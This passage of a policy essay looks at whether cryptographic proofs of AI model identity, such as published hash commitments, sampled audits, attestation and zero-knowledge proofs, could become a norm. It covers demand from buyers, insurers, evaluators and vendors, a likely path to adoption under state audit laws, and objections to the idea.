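There is little public evidence that buyers ask for cryptographic proof. They mostly ask for documents and certificates. In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to request items such as model cards and acceptable-use policies when they buy language models. Anthropic had its AI management certified under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025, which suggests that such certificates have some commercial value. Large customers may negotiate stricter terms in private contracts, but the four services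 Ansari reviewed would presumably advertise proofs if many customers wanted them.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other developers' models alongside their own, and they could refuse to list a model without a signed commitment. That would turn a small request into a general practice. Ansari cites earlier work proposing that computing providers act as record-keepers and verifiers for governments. However, proofs would also be a check on the platforms, since a platform could run a different version of a model from the one the developer supplied. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so they have reasons to be lenient as well as strict.

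Insurers can charge a company more if it can't show that it controls a risk. In late 2025, several large US insurers were seeking permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies, which suggests they found the risk hard to price. A proof of model identity would remove only a small part of that uncertainty. Suppose an insurer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a developer will serve an untested model by mistake and cause a $200 million claim. The expected cost is $200,000 a year. If regular checks halved the chance, they would justify a discount of at most $100,000. At *Sable*'s price, 300 proofs a week would cost about $1,000 a year in computing, but one engineer to maintain the system would cost more than the discount.

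Evaluators may have the easiest request to make. They can ask for a commitment before they begin a test and print it in their report, which takes little effort and protects them if the developer later changes the model. CIO Dive notes that companies could already seek independent testing before California passed its laws, so evaluators don't need a new power to do this. But they need enough bargaining strength to insist, and the dispute over OpenAI's embedded evaluators suggests that some lack it.

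Suppliers are more enthusiastic. Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that Attestable plans to sell proofs to AI laboratories, governments and large organisations in sectors like finance and defence. The company's chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, wants the technology to become part of regulation and of agreements between organisations. He has an interest in this, since a rule requiring such proofs would create his market. Attestable has 15 employees, and the article names no customers.

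The funding is weak evidence of demand, because investors in a young company are betting on a market that may appear later. The company announced the funding in August 2026, when AI agents' attacks on outside companies were in the news, but Bar-On told Calcalist that it had raised the money in November 2025. One investor recalled that they reached an agreement five days after sitting together at a baseball game. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least 100 times as much on embedded evaluation as the company raised, which suggests that developers currently see human evaluators as the main answer.

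### A plausible sequence

Developers could start by publishing a commitment to each model they release. This needs no new law and reveals almost nothing. A large service may run several copies of a model, each rounded differently to suit a different chip, so each copy has its own hash. The developer could put all the hashes in a Merkle tree, publish only the root, and then show an evaluator which copy she had tested. The lack of a common format could delay this step, as could lawyers who see a permanent record as a liability. The practice could also fail to spread, as in Granovetter's model, if one developer starts and no other sees that as enough reason to follow.

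Auditors could then check a sample of answers against those commitments. The Illinois audits are the best opportunity, and they may not need zero-knowledge proofs at first. An auditor with access to the developer's premises could rerun answers on a machine there, using a method such as DiFR to allow for rounding, and take away only the results. The weights would stay on the premises, but the auditor would have to check that the machine had not been rigged.

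She also needs answers to check. Many business customers pay for a service that keeps none of their data, so the developer may have no record of their requests. The auditor could instead buy access like any other customer and send 25 ordinary requests a month. After a year she would have 300 answers, usually enough to detect substitution if it affected 1 per cent of answers, provided that the developer could not recognise her accounts.

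The main obstacle to this step is a shortage of auditors who understand both AI and cryptography. Developers could also argue that rerunning answers isn't "reasonably necessary" to audit compliance with a law with no mention of model identity. Zero-knowledge proofs would become more useful later, when customers, foreign regulators, rival developers and others who can't enter the building want to check the same claims.

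Legal recognition would probably come last. In its mildest form, a regulator would issue guidance saying that it accepts certain proofs as evidence that a developer has met certain duties. A legal presumption would be stronger, and a requirement strongest. California's working groups could start work on such guidance, since SB 813 requires them to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. A federal rule could also spread quickly. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own incident-reporting and audit rules if the state's emergency agency designates that law as at least equivalent.

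Recognition could fail because courts and regulators have no agreed test for a good proof, or because Congress overrides the state laws without replacing their audits. People also disagree about how much to reward compliance. In its framework, Anthropic opposes any immunity or presumption against liability for developers that follow a federal safety law. This is reasonable because a company can follow every rule and still be careless, but denying these protections would remove one of the strongest incentives to produce proofs.

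The legal dates leave little time to agree on a format and test a method. If these aren't ready by 2028, the first auditors will get used to working without them, and firms that have paid for one kind of audit may resist changing to another.

### Objections to making proof a norm

Companies might prove trivial facts for publicity. A developer could truthfully advertise that "every answer comes with a cryptographic proof" when the proof shows only that an ineffective filter ran. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing which statements are to be proved and publishing them in plain language, along with what the statements don't cover. The Illinois law forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might cover a company that presented a proof of identity as a proof of safety. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a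 regulator would struggle to punish an advertisement that was accurate but gave the wrong impression.

A more serious worry is that lawmakers will write rules around what is easy to prove. Model identity is easier to state exactly than the adequacy of a safeguard, so a legislature that wanted impressive technology might regulate model identity and neglect safeguards. The current laws don't have this problem. The Illinois auditor has to assess internal controls and explain any material deviations, which no proof can do. Proofs could take over routine checks and give the auditor more time for this work, but the danger is that a developer or government might use them as a reason to cut the auditor's budget.

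A norm could also hurt small developers. The compulsory Illinois audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a norm has no such threshold. A hospital used to receiving proofs from OpenAI may expect them from a start-up with ten employees. Signing a model file takes very little work, so buyers can reasonably expect it of every developer. Sampled checks of a running service need more engineering, and buyers could expect them only for the largest services or the most dangerous capabilities.

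Anyone can hash the weights that open-weight developers publish, and recomputation doesn't expose a secret. But these developers often don't run the service, and users can modify the model or run it on their own computers, so the original developer couldn't meet a norm that required it to prove every answer. It would make more sense to expect proofs from whoever runs the model for the public. Ansari treats models running on consumer hardware as a gap in this kind of oversight, and a norm among companies would not close it.

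A norm based on attestation would depend on a few chip makers. Nvidia, AMD and Intel would effectively vouch for much of the industry, and a flaw in one company's chips could undermine evidence from many developers. Google designs its own AI chips, so it would be vouching partly for itself. A developer using older chips or ones from an unfamiliar supplier might be unable to take part, however careful it was.

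Regulators could avoid writing this dependence on chipmakers into the rules by specifying the claim to be proved and how certain the evidence must be, then letting developers choose the method. Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted chip, and recomputation can check an answer on a chip from a different maker. For now, though, attestation is the cheapest way to cover every request rather than a sample, so requiring complete coverage would still favour chipmakers.
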